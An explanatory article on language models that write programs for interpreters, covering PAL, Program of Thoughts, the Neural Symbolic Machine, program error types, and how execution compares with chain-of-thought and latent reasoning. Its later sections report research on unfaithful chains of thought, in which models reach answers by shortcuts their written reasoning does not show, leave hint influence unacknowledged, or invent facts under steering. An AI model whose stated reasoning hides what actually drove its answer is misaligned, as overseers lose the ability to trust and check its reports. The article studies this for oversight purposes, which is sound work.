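# Language models that write programs for an interpreter: what can be inspected, checked and constrained

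## Models that write programs and interpreters that run them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Usually, it takes a question and works out the answer entirely inside the network. In some systems, the model instead writes a short program, ordinary software runs it, and the result becomes the answer. People can read, test and restrict this program, as they have done with other programs for some seventy years, whereas the rest of the process is very hard to inspect. How much the program helps depends on which part of the process one wants to inspect.

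### The network, the program and the interpreter

Such a network is a sequence model, which produces text or code one token at a time. A token is a small chunk of text, such as a word, part of a word, a number or a bracket. At each step the network takes in all the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The network computes many vectors (lists of numbers), called hidden activations, between the input and those probabilities. Anyone who runs the model can print them, but they have no fixed human-readable meaning, so a printout explains very little.

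An interpreter is conventional software outside the network that runs a program by fixed rules. Most of the work below uses Python, which has its own interpreter. A database engine does the same job for database queries, and a solver does it for logical formulas. Unless a program depends on something like the clock or a random number, the interpreter takes the same steps and returns the same result, called the program's denotation, every time it runs that program on the same data.

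A small problem shows the difference this makes. Two boards have a total length of 10, and one is 2 longer than the other. How long is the longer one?

A model can answer directly with the single token "6", doing any arithmetic in its hidden activations. A reader can confirm the answer, since 6 and 4 add up to 10 and differ by 2, but cannot see how the model reached it. If the model had answered 7, the output would not show where it went wrong.

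Or the model can write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language before the answer: "Take away the extra 2 and 8 remains. Half of 8 is 4, so the shorter board is 4. The longer one is 4 + 2 = 6." This is much easier to follow. Still, the network produced every number in it the same way it produced the words, as a likely next token, and no outside software divided 8 by 2. The arithmetic may slip. The steps may also be unfaithful, meaning that they read well but did not really produce the answer. (Some newer designs drop the writing altogether and pass the intermediate steps along as hidden vectors, which is known as latent reasoning.)

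Finally, the model can write a program:

```
total = 10
diff = 2
short = (total - diff) / 2
return short + diff
```

The surrounding software wraps these lines in a function, since Python allows `return` only there, and hands them to the interpreter. The interpreter stores 10 and 2 under their names, subtracts to get 8, halves that to get 4, adds 2 and returns 6, a number the model never wrote. Python displays it as 6.0 because its division sign always yields a decimal number. A user can change the total in the first line to 14 and run the program again without the model, and the interpreter will return 8.

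The rest of the computation still took place in the model's hidden activations, as it would have for a direct answer. This included selecting the relevant numbers from the question, naming them and finding the formula that connected them.

### Program-aided models in 2022

This idea took its modern form in November 2022, when two groups independently arrived at nearly the same method. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) described it in *PAL*, short for program-aided language models, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Both groups used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, without retraining it, and put a few worked examples before each new question. In PAL, each example pairs a question with a program but omits the final answer, so the model writes a program in the same style and the interpreter computes the answer. Gao and colleagues describe their method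 as a very general form of semantic parsing, the older practice of translating a sentence into a formal query. Earlier systems such as the Neural Symbolic Machine had done this with small special-purpose languages.

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 19.7% when it answered directly, 65.6% with a chain of thought and 72.0% with PAL. Gao and colleagues then built a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain of thought fell to 23.1%, while PAL fell only to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 chains of thought they compared across the two versions, the written reasoning was nearly identical, so the model's mistakes were mostly in the arithmetic rather than the plan.

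To test whether the interpreter mattered or code was simply a good format for reasoning, Gao and colleagues had the model write the same kind of Python and then state the result itself, without an interpreter. It solved 23.2% of GSM8K problems, barely more than when it answered directly, so the benefit came from running the program.

Chen and colleagues tested programs on eight datasets, five of word problems and three of questions about financial reports, and found an average gain over chain of thought of about 12 percentage points. The gain was largest on FinQA, a financial dataset with figures in the millions, where the score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. They argue that long calculations go badly in prose because errors accumulate. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time will get fifty in a row right less than 1% of the time. Adding a calculator to chain of thought raised the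 GSM8K score only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs.

Descriptive variable names improved the model's accuracy, even though names make no difference to the interpreter. When Chen and colleagues replaced the descriptive names with a, b and c, accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.6% to 60.2%. When they asked for one final equation instead of a step-by-step program, accuracy was 45.8%. The style that helps the model is also the easiest for people to follow. But a name doesn't guarantee what a variable holds. A model could store the length of the longer board under `short`, and the program would run just the same.

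These numbers are now out of date. The method needed a model that was reasonably good at code (with the weaker text-davinci-001, chain of thought beat PAL), and Chen and colleagues doubted that it suited commonsense questions, which involve little calculation. Better models also narrowed the gap on easy arithmetic. With GPT-4, chain of thought scored 92.0% on GSM8K and programs scored 97.2%, though the gap on FinQA was still wide, at 58.2% against 74.0%. As models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, the case for having them write programs rests less on accuracy and relatively more on being able to examine the program.

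### Generated code in today's agents

Programs of this kind have since spread beyond word problems, mainly through agents, which are models that take actions and respond to the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding code that calls the model's tools and feeds the results back. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces a line from PAL and program of thoughts to models that learn tool use in training, first from examples and later from rewards. In the usual design, the model requests one action at a time by filling in a structured JSON record. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) proposes that the model instead write a program that calls the tools, and gives an example in which this cuts the text the model must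 process from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* makes the same proposal. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes JSON as still the dominant interface in deployed systems. Usage figures also suggest that model-written programs have spread, although they count all code that agents work on, not only programs written to answer a question. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of 998,481 sampled tool calls. Anthropic also reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

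Patel and colleagues also compared the two designs. They gave 14 models 309 tasks from a standard tool-calling benchmark, once with JSON and once with Python, and 11 of the 14 did at least as well with Python. Most of the individual gains are within the margin of error, and the paper does not claim significance for any single model. The other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, each scored 20 to 27 points lower with Python because they made the same mistake in how they wrote the code down.

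### Four ways for a program to be wrong

That mistake is one of four kinds worth distinguishing, because different safeguards catch them. Each line below replaces the corresponding line in the correct board program.

| Kind of error | Faulty line | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | `short = (total - diff / 2` | The bracket never closes. Python cannot parse the program and runs none of it. |
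| Type error | `return short + "2"` | The quotation marks turn 2 into a piece of text. Python stops at this line, because it cannot add text to a number. |
| Run-time error | `short = (total - diff) / (diff - 2)` | Every value is a number, but the divisor comes to 0. Python stops at this line. |
| Wrong but runnable program | `return total / 2 + diff` | Python returns 7 and prints no error message. |

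Syntax errors are the easiest to deal with because they are found before the program runs, but they can still do a lot of damage when they are frequent. In the comparison by Patel and colleagues, the three models that did badly wrote a backslash and the letter n instead of a line break, so any script longer than one line failed to parse and scored zero. The paper says that results divide by model generation, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had this problem, while the older GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, both from August 2025, did not.

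Python separates type errors from run-time errors less sharply than many languages do. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the official Python tutorial, groups adding a number to text with dividing by zero because both are exceptions, errors that Python detects only during execution. An error in a branch that seldom runs may therefore go unnoticed for a long time. Type errors differ from other exceptions in that software, such as the Python type checker mypy, can find them from the program's text alone. mypy's documentation gives the example of a program that asks for the user's favourite number and adds 1 to the reply. The reply arrives as text, so mypy flags the addition without running the program.

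Division by zero is harder to catch this way because it depends on particular values. If the difference were 3 instead of 2, the faulty line in the table would run. A checker whose only information about `diff` is that it is a number has no grounds for rejecting the line.

The error in the last row is troublesome because the interpreter cannot detect it. Adding the difference to half the total is an easy mistake to make, and it would make the boards 7 and 3, which differ by 4 instead of 2. The program parses, gives every operation the kind of value it accepts, and runs to the end. The interpreter carries out the instructions correctly but has no access to the question about boards. Gao and colleagues carefully describe the interpreter's work as "correct by construction, given the right program", so the guarantee does not cover mistakes in the program itself.

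Some early evidence suggests that most failures came from wrong values or faulty logic in the program. Chen and colleagues examined 198 numerical questions that their method had failed on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text. In 47% of the cases, the formula was right but the model had put a wrong value into it. In 33%, the values were right but the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct answers after all. The breakdown has no separate category for programs that crashed. These proportions come from one dataset and one model from 2022, so they should not be applied to current systems. However, an interpreter will still accept a figure taken from the wrong row of a table.

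### Inspected, checked, constrained

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built around code, lists three advantages of code over natural language: it is executable, inspectable and stateful (it keeps a record of progress between steps). For someone who wants to oversee a model, the case for generated programs rests on three claims that people often treat as one.

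One claim is that a person can read such a program and work out how it produced the result. This is clearly true for the board problem, but less obvious for a program of several hundred lines or a reader in a hurry. Fu and colleagues also state that a model's internal latent reasoning is not itself code, so reading a program does not reveal why the model chose it. The model may also do some of the calculation outside the program. In the tests by Patel and colleagues that required a chain of tool calls, the models worked out the intermediate values themselves and wrote them into the script as finished numbers. In the extreme case, a model could write `return 6`, a valid program that gives the answer without showing any of the calculation.

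Another claim is that programs can be checked, meaning that conventional software can establish, for example, that they parse, that their types fit, or that they pass a set of tests. A check guarantees only the property it covers. A type checker would catch `short + "2"` but would accept the program that returns 7.

Programs can also be constrained, either in what the model writes or in what the program may do when it runs. Chen and colleagues used simple versions of both. Without worked examples to imitate, their model sometimes put its reasoning into comments, which the interpreter ignores, so they lowered the probability of the "#" token that opens a comment in Python. Because generated code might do damage, for instance by deleting a directory, they also blocked it from importing any additional modules. They called this a brute-force measure that worked for mathematics but might get in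 the way elsewhere. Agents that handle real files and accounts can do more harm, and Anthropic notes that running their code requires a secure environment with sandboxing (isolation from the rest of the machine), resource limits and monitoring, which adds overhead that direct tool calls avoid.

A program can have any one of these properties without the others. A sandbox can stop a program from accessing any files without catching a wrong formula. A thousand lines of generated code may pass every type check and still be too hard for anyone to follow. The program that returns 7 is short, well typed and harmless to run, but only a reader who remembers the question would notice that it is wrong.

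## How a Neural Symbolic Machine answers a question

The Neural Symbolic Machine, a forerunner of program-aided models, is a useful example because it is small and complete. Liang, Berant and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Symbolic Machines*, built it to answer questions such as "largest city in the US" from a database. A neural network, called the "programmer", writes a short program, and an interpreter, called the "computer", runs it one expression at a time. As the network writes, the interpreter also restricts which token can come next. A third part, the "manager", supplies the questions and scores the answers during training.

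### The database and the four functions

The facts come from Freebase, a large public database that went offline in 2016. Each fact is a triple that connects one entity to another through a property, for example (Abraham Lincoln, place of birth, Hodgenville). Numbers and dates count as entities too. Liang and colleagues removed the properties that had little to do with world knowledge or had text as their values. This left about 23,000 properties, 82 million entities and 417 million triples.

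The interpreter runs a tiny version of Lisp, a programming language in which every expression is written in brackets and starts with a function name. This version has only four functions, and each argument is either a variable (r), which holds a list of entities, or a property (p).

| Expression | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `(Hop r p)` | One variable, one property | All entities that can be reached from an entity in r through p |
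| `(ArgMax r p)` | One variable, one property | The entity or entities in r with the highest value of p |
| `(ArgMin r p)` | One variable, one property | The entity or entities in r with the lowest value of p |
| `(Filter r1 r2 p)` | Two variables, one property | The entities in r1 that p connects to some entity in r2 |

If K is the set of all triples, `(Hop r p)` returns {e₂ | e₁ ∈ r, (e₁, p, e₂) ∈ K}. The paper's formula for ArgMax mistakenly compares each entity's value only with other values of the same entity, so it would return every city with a recorded population. The worked example shows that the comparison should cover all entities in r.

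A program is a list of these expressions followed by the word `Return`. It has no loops or conditions, which Liang and colleagues considered unnecessary for most questions of this kind. They chose ordinary code over learned operations because networks that learn to add or sort tend to make mistakes on inputs longer than those in their training data, while a coded sorting routine works on a list of any length.

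### One question, token by token

An entity linker, a piece of software separate from the network, first matches names in the question to entities in Freebase. For "largest city in the US", it finds "US", and the interpreter stores the matching entity in a variable named R1. The network's encoder then processes the question word by word, and its decoder writes the program.

| Token written | What the interpreter allows here | What the interpreter then does |
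|---|---|---|
| `(` | An opening bracket or `Return` | – |
| `Hop` | A function name | – |
| `R1` | A variable | Looks up the properties that lead out of the US |
| `!CityIn` | One of those properties | – |
| `)` | A closing bracket | Runs the expression and stores the list of US cities as R2 |
| `(` | An opening bracket or `Return` | – |
| `ArgMax` | A function name | – |
| `R2` | A variable, now R1 or R2 | Looks up the properties of the cities in R2 |
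| `Population` | One of those properties | – |
| `)` | A closing bracket | Runs the expression and stores New York City as R3 |
| `Return` | An opening bracket or `Return` | Gives back the value of R3, the last variable it computed |

The exclamation mark reverses a property: `CityIn` leads from a city to its country, and `!CityIn` leads from a country to its cities.

As soon as the decoder writes a closing bracket, the interpreter runs the expression, saves the result under a new name and adds that name to the tokens the decoder can use. Saving results as variables puts the program's steps in the order the interpreter runs them, so a reader can stop after any line and look at the list it produced. In ordinary nested Lisp, the program would begin with `ArgMax`, and the search for cities would sit inside it.

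The slides that Liang, Berant and colleagues (2017) presented with the paper include a program that the trained system wrote for "what college did russell wilson go to?" With shorter property names and variables named as in the trace above, it reads:

```
(Hop R1 education)
(Hop R2 institution)
(Filter R3 R0 notable_types)
```

Here R1 is Russell Wilson, R0 is the category "College/University", and R2 and R3 are the results of the first two lines. Freebase connects a person to education records, and each record to an institution, so the program needs two hops to get from Wilson to the schools. The last line keeps only the colleges and universities among them. Someone who knows how Freebase is organised can follow the program, and could spot the mistake if the last line were missing and the answer included a high school.

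### Variables without their values

The network picks `R2` by name but never receives the list of cities. Instead, it uses a key, a vector that stands for the variable. For an entity from the question, the key is the average of the encoder's hidden activations over the words of the name. For a computed result, it is the decoder's hidden activation at the closing bracket. The 2017 slides compare these keys to the names and comments that people use to keep track of intermediate results.

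A key therefore reflects how a variable was produced, not what it contains. The key for R2 would be the same if Freebase listed only three American cities. Liang and colleagues also replaced the names in each question with a placeholder, so the network received "who plays ENT in ENT ENT" instead of "who plays meg in family guy". This forced the network to rely on the other words instead of memorising a program for each entity. Without the placeholders, the validation score was 2.0 points lower.

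Because the values are kept outside the network, it needs no vectors for 82 million entities and can refer to a list of ten thousand cities as easily as a list of one. A model that writes Python can skip the calculation and write `return 6`, but the Neural Symbolic Machine can't write an answer directly, because it has no token for "New York City" and can only name functions, variables and properties. Every answer has to come from the database through the steps in the program, though those steps may be wrong.

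The drawback is that the network cannot respond to a strange result. If the second hop for Russell Wilson returned a high school as well as a college, only the wording of the question could lead the network to add the filter.

### Code assistance

Liang and colleagues call the restrictions in the middle column of the trace "code assistance", after the code editor features that suggest valid completions. At each step, the interpreter lists the valid tokens, and the decoder gives every other token a probability of zero. This is an early form of constrained decoding, which later systems apply to entire programming languages.

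Part of the check is grammatical. Only a function name can follow an opening bracket, and only a variable can follow `Hop`. The interpreter can apply these rules from the tokens alone.

The other part depends on the data. After `(Hop r`, the interpreter allows only the properties that at least one entity in r has, that is, the set {p | e ∈ r, (e, p, e′) ∈ K}. It can do this because it has already executed the earlier expressions, so the contents of r are available. A conventional compiler could not do this for a computed variable, because it works on the text of a program before anything has run.

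The second check eliminates the most choices. There are fewer than ten functions and fewer than ten variables to choose from, but 23,000 properties. Allowing only properties connected to the current entities leaves fewer than 100 on average. The reduction multiplies with each step. Two hops in a row could use 529 million pairs of properties (23,000 × 23,000), but with 100 choices at each hop there are only 10,000. Without this reduction, a search would be unlikely to find any good programs.

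Code assistance prevents three of the four kinds of error in the board problem: syntax errors, type errors and run-time errors. A `Hop` that passes the check also always returns at least one entity. A program that runs but is wrong can still get through. For example, place of birth and place of death are both valid properties of Abraham Lincoln, so the check allows either one. If a question asks where someone died and Freebase has no place of death for that person, the mask removes the correct property, and the network has to pick another one that runs without error but returns something else.

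### Training through an interpreter

The system learned from WebQuestionsSP, a dataset that Yih, Richardson and colleagues made from an earlier collection of questions gathered through Google's search suggestions (*The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, 2016). It has 3,098 training questions and 1,639 test questions, each with an answer and a correct database query. Liang and colleagues used only the answers, an approach known as weak supervision, because writing programs by hand is expensive.

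Yih and colleagues had found evidence against that assumption. They gave 50 of the questions to one expert, who took 82 seconds per question to find the answers on the Freebase website but 21 seconds to build a query with a purpose-made interface. The answers were about equally accurate, at 92% and 94%. The test was small and used mostly simple questions, so it is weak evidence of how much work it takes to label longer programs.

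Learning from answers alone is difficult because the interpreter prevents the usual method of training. Training software normally calculates how a tiny change to each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would change the error, then moves all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it. These rates of change are called the gradient. Calculating them through the whole system requires every step from the parameters to the error to be smooth, and the interpreter's step is not. A small change to a parameter might raise the probability of `Population` from 0.40 to 0.41, but the interpreter still receives the same token and returns the same city. If the change is large enough to make the network choose another property, the answer changes abruptly. Neither case gives the software a useful gradient. Some other systems of the time kept every step smooth by making execution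 "soft", with numerical weights in place of definite results, but Liang and colleagues argued that this could not work on a database as large as Freebase.

Training uses REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that needs only a score from the interpreter. The score, or reward, is the answer's F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned entities that are correct) and recall (the share of correct entities that the program returned). For the dataset's question about what Michelle Obama does for a living, the expected answer is writer and lawyer. A program that returns only "writer" has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3.

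The aim is to maximise the expected reward over all questions x and programs a, where θ stands for the parameters:

```
J_RL(θ) = Σ_x Σ_a P_θ(a | x) · R(x, a)
```

Its gradient is

```
∇J_RL(θ) = Σ_x Σ_a P_θ(a | x) · [R(x, a) − B(x)] · ∇ log P_θ(a | x)
```

B(x) is a baseline, equal to the network's current expected reward on that question. The reward enters as a plain number, so the training software doesn't have to differentiate the interpreter, only the probability that the network gives to a program, which is smooth. Lao (2017) points out in *Neural Symbolic Language Understanding* that this is almost the same gradient as for ordinary training on example programs, except that each program has a weight of P × (R − B).

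Suppose the network considers three programs for a question, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. The baseline is 0.4, and the weights are −0.20, +0.18 and +0.02. Training makes the first program less likely, the second more likely and the third very slightly more likely. All the tokens in a program share its weight, so the correct parts of a failed program become less likely along with the mistake. This remains a problem in current systems. *GAPD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reward for the final answer gives little information about which action went wrong.

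There are too many possible programs to sum over, so Liang and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial programs at each step. They then treated the k finished programs as the only ones. But an untrained network gives good programs tiny probabilities, so the search drops them if the beam is small. Every remaining program then scores zero, and the gradient is zero. A large beam makes the search slow, and the good programs still have almost no weight.

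To get past this, they first ran a simpler procedure, iterative maximum likelihood. It searches with a beam of 100, records the best program so far for each question (the one with the highest reward, and the shortest if there is a tie), and trains the network to make those programs more probable:

```
J_ML(θ) = Σ_x log P_θ(a_best(x) | x)
```

The improved network then finds better programs in the next search, and the cycle usually repeats for five to eight rounds. Training leaves out questions for which the search has found nothing useful. The search starts with easy programs that use only `Hop` and at most two expressions, then adds `Filter` and allows up to three. With this gradual start, the best programs it found had an average F1 of 89.5, compared with 78.5 without it.

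Iterative maximum likelihood has its own weaknesses. The best program it finds may be spurious, meaning that it gets the right answer by accident. For example, it may use place of birth to answer a question about place of death when the two are the same. The network also never trains on bad programs as negative examples, so it has trouble telling similar properties apart, such as parents, siblings and children.

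The final method combines the two. It keeps the recorded programs but discards the trained network and starts REINFORCE from new random parameters, because continuing from the old ones gave worse results. For each question, it scales the probabilities of the five programs in the beam down to a total of 0.9 and gives the remaining 0.1 to the recorded program. Suppose the recorded program has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. Even if the untrained network gives the recorded program a probability near zero, the baseline is about 0.1 and the program's weight is about 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, which is enough to learn from. The other programs' rewards are below the baseline, so they lose probability.

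The extra 0.1 biases the gradient, because it does not come from the network's own probabilities, and it also reinforces any spurious program that was recorded. *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (Liang, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) later addressed the bias by weighting remembered programs according to the network's probabilities, with a minimum weight that mostly matters early in training. A system trained this way answered 46.3% of questions correctly on WikiTableQuestions and 74.9% on WikiSQL, two datasets of questions about tables.

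### Results in 2016 and since

Combining iterative maximum likelihood with REINFORCE gave an F1 of 67.2 on the 620 questions that Liang and colleagues set aside for validation, compared with 60.1 for iterative maximum likelihood alone and 47.8 for REINFORCE alone. The combined method scored 83.0 on its training questions, so it was still overfitting heavily.

On the test set, the main comparison is with STAGG, an earlier system with hand-designed features. Yih and colleagues had trained one version on answers only and another on both answers and the correct queries.

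| System | Trained on | Test F1 | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGG | Answers only | 66.8 | 58.8% |
| Neural Symbolic Machine | Answers only | 69.0 | 59.5% |
| STAGG | Answers and full queries | 71.7 | 63.9% |

Liang and colleagues say that their system closed half the gap between weak and full supervision. That is about right for F1, where it closed 2.2 points of a 4.9-point gap. For exactly right answers, it closed only 0.7 points of a 5.1-point gap, or about a seventh.

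Most of the programs were also short. About 63% had one expression, 30% had two and 7% had three. F1 was 73.5 for one expression, 59.9 for two and 70.3 for three, but the three-expression programs mostly answered a few recurring types of question, such as who plays a certain character. These results show that the method worked for simple lookups, but they give much less evidence about how it would handle long chains of reasoning. The search failed to find a good program for an estimated 10% or more of questions. For about another 20%, a good program was in the beam but the network ranked another one higher.

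The dataset has problems too. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked 100 of its test questions by hand and judged only 52% of them correct. For example, the expected answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005. Some of the other answers were once right but are now outdated, which matters less for a system that uses an old copy of Freebase. Still, an F1 of 69.0 measures agreement with these labels, not the share of questions that the system answered correctly.

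The Neural Symbolic Machine's scores are low by current standards, and its network is tiny, with about 80,000 parameters according to the 2017 slides. *KBQA-R1* (2025) uses a language model with 8 billion parameters and reaches an F1 of 83.4 on the same dataset. Sun and colleagues reached 86.1 with a model of the same size. Neither figure is directly comparable with the Neural Symbolic Machine's, because both newer systems also learn from the correct queries, and *KBQA-R1* receives the linked entities as part of its input.

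The design is still useful, although the scores are out of date. The model in *KBQA-R1* builds its query from six typed actions, including close equivalents of `Hop` and `ArgMax`. Its training reward is the F1 of the answer minus the average for a group of attempts. When the model proposes a property, software compares it with the current entity's properties in Freebase and rejects it if none is similar enough. Without this check, F1 fell from 83.4 to 64.1. The same actions and feedback also helped much larger models without special training for the task. On 200 of the questions, Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 54.2 when it wrote database queries directly and 76.7 when it used the restricted actions.

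The biggest change is that, after each action, *KBQA-R1* adds the entities it found, or an error message, to the text that the model processes next. When the researchers made the model write all its actions at once, without seeing any results, F1 dropped to 63.2.

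## How execution differs from reasoning in hidden activations

In the Neural Symbolic Machine and *KBQA-R1*, the network chooses the steps and conventional software carries them out. A model that reasons in prose or in hidden vectors does both jobs itself. This difference matters because it changes what the final answer depends on.

### Three formulas for an answer

Let x be the question, D the data, z a program and y an answer. The network writes program z with probability p(z | x), and exec(z, D) is the result of running it. The probability that the system returns y is

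```
p(y | x, D) = Σ_z p(z | x) · 1[exec(z, D) = y]
```

where the last term is 1 if the program returns y and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, for the board problem, the network writes the program from earlier with probability 0.7, the equally correct `return (total + diff) / 2` with probability 0.1, and the faulty `return total / 2 + diff` with probability 0.2. The system then returns 6 with probability 0.8 and 7 with probability 0.2. The network affects the answer only through the text of the program. Once that text exists, neither the question nor the hidden activations can change the result. (In *KBQA-R1*, earlier results also influence the rest of the program, but the database software still computes all of them.)

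With a chain of thought, z is prose and the network produces the answer as well:

```
p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)
```

When the network writes its answer, its input contains both the question and the chain of thought, but nothing forces it to use the chain. It may compute the answer from the question in its hidden activations and give that answer regardless of what it wrote in the chain, a bypass that an interpreter rules out.

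With latent reasoning, the intermediate steps are vectors. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the process roughly as

```
h_t = F(x, e_1, …, e_t)        e_(t+1) = g(h_t)
y is drawn from p(y | x, e_1, …, e_K)
```

F is the network, and h_t is its hidden activation at step t. The function g either leaves that activation unchanged or applies a small learned transformation, and the result becomes the next input. After K steps, the network writes its answer. Because the question is still in the input, the network can still answer without relying on the steps, which are no longer readable.

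In the board problem, if someone changes `diff = 2` to `diff = 4`, the interpreter must return 7, because it subtracts 4 to get 6, halves that to get 3 and adds 4. Anyone can work this out before running the program. If someone instead edits the chain of thought to begin "Take away the extra 4 and 6 remains" and lets the model continue, the result is less certain. The model may halve 6, add 4 and arrive at 7, or it may go back to the question, which still gives a difference of 2, and answer 6. Latent reasoning has no written 2 to change. A researcher could alter one of the vectors, but would not know which alteration turns a difference of 2 into a difference of 4.

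Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the bypass as a shortcut from the prompt P to the answer A that avoids the chain C. They set three conditions for a faithful chain:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains for someone who has only the chain.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the chain is known.
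- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the chain, so changing the chain can change the answer.

A deterministic program meets the first two conditions exactly because z and D together determine y, so H(y | z, D) = 0 and I(x; y | z, D) = 0. It meets the last one because the interpreter receives no other input. But the program `return 6` also meets all three conditions, so they do not guarantee that the text shows the calculation.

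### Whether models use the chains they write

The formula for a chain of thought allows a model to bypass the written steps, but only experiments can show whether models do. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) ran the closest laboratory version of the board edit in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*. They trained small networks on two-step arithmetic problems such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. (The numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96.) Then they replaced the 18 in the written step with a random number. If the new number is 30, a model that uses the written step computes 30 − 19 and answers 11, while a model that bypasses it works from the original problem and answers 96.

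Both strategies give perfect answers on clean data, so accuracy there doesn't show which one a network uses. The share of wrong written steps in the training data determined which one the networks learned. When it was low, they reasoned step by step. Above a certain error rate, changing the written step barely changed the answer, because the original problem had become the better predictor of the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks learn the step-by-step strategy on clean data because it is simpler, with one operation to learn instead of two. These were three-layer networks trained on a single task, so the threshold is weak evidence about large models. An interpreter can't skip the written step, because it never receives the original problem.

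Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the bypass in five general-purpose models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four kinds of two-choice question, such as whether a statement about sport is plausible. They tried to predict each model's final answer by applying a simple linear test to its hidden activations just before it began its chain. On most tasks the test had an AUC above 0.9, meaning it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time. When they replaced the chain with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The main exception was one model on the sports questions, where 52% changed. Prediction was weaker on logical deduction, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.88. Chains improved accuracy most on that task, so the models probably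 worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the models were writing. The models often changed their answers and sometimes made up facts that fit the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then gave the answer this would support.

However, when Cox and colleagues substituted a misleading chain, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though chains did little to improve accuracy on those questions. A model may therefore follow a misleading chain even on questions it could answer without one.

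Adding hints to the prompt gives more direct evidence of a shortcut. Jia and colleagues took difficult science questions where a hint had changed a model's answer, and had four other language models judge whether the chain acknowledged the hint's influence. The judges found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B but only 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. In nearly half of the second model's cases, a reader of the chain would not have learned what had changed the answer.

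Other experiments have found a closer connection between a model's written reasoning and its answer. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tested a model that makes navigation decisions from visual input and found that replacing only the written reasoning changed its decisions. The model might just have been copying phrases such as "turn right", so another test kept the reasoning plausible and reversed only the direction it concluded with. The model's planned paths still became less accurate.

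Editing a single step can also understate how much a model relies on its chain. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing one step rarely had a meaningful effect, because chains are repetitive and the model can recover the answer from the other steps. So if someone edits the 2 in the board problem's chain and the answer stays at 6, this does not prove that the model ignored the chain. An interpreter, by contrast, uses whatever value is stored in `diff`, even if other parts of the program imply a different one.

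Jia and colleagues tried to block the shortcut during training. In one method, the answer tokens cannot draw directly on the prompt while the training software calculates an update, so what the model learns has to pass through the chain. This and related methods generally made the models rely more on their chains and made shortcuts more visible in them. The block applies only during training, so the model has full access to the prompt again when people use it, whereas an interpreter always does the calculation without access to the question.

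### Reasoning that never becomes text

Most research on latent reasoning studies two methods, Coconut and CODI. Normally, the software picks one token at each step and discards the rest of the information in the last hidden activation. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that Coconut skips this choice and feeds the activation back in as if it were a word's vector. In principle, a vector can keep several possible next steps open instead of committing to one, as a written token must. CODI does much the same but first passes each activation through a small extra network.

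Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut's training replaces the written steps with vectors one stage at a time, while CODI's training matches the model's activations to those of a version that writes out its steps. The main attraction of both methods is that they use fewer tokens. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026), a small CODI model solved 42.2% of problems in a version of GSM8K, using about 12 tokens per problem. A model of the same size that wrote out its steps solved 41.6%, using 31 tokens. With a larger model, writing out the steps gave the higher score, 59.4% against 56.0% for CODI.

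Dilgren and Wiegreffe then tried to read the vectors by listing the ten tokens that each one most resembled. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, and 30, 40 and 70 appeared at or near the top of successive lists. Across four models, the lists contained a complete expected solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, but for only 24% to 36% of wrongly answered ones. Solutions taken from other problems appeared 2% to 8% of the time, so the matches were not due to chance.

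These figures assume the reader can take some numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate for three of the four models was only 8% to 17%, because their vectors held intermediate results but usually not the numbers that produced them. The vectors also rarely contained a plus or times sign. Someone who finds a 30 therefore has to work out that it came from 10 × 3, whereas in a program they can read the operation directly.

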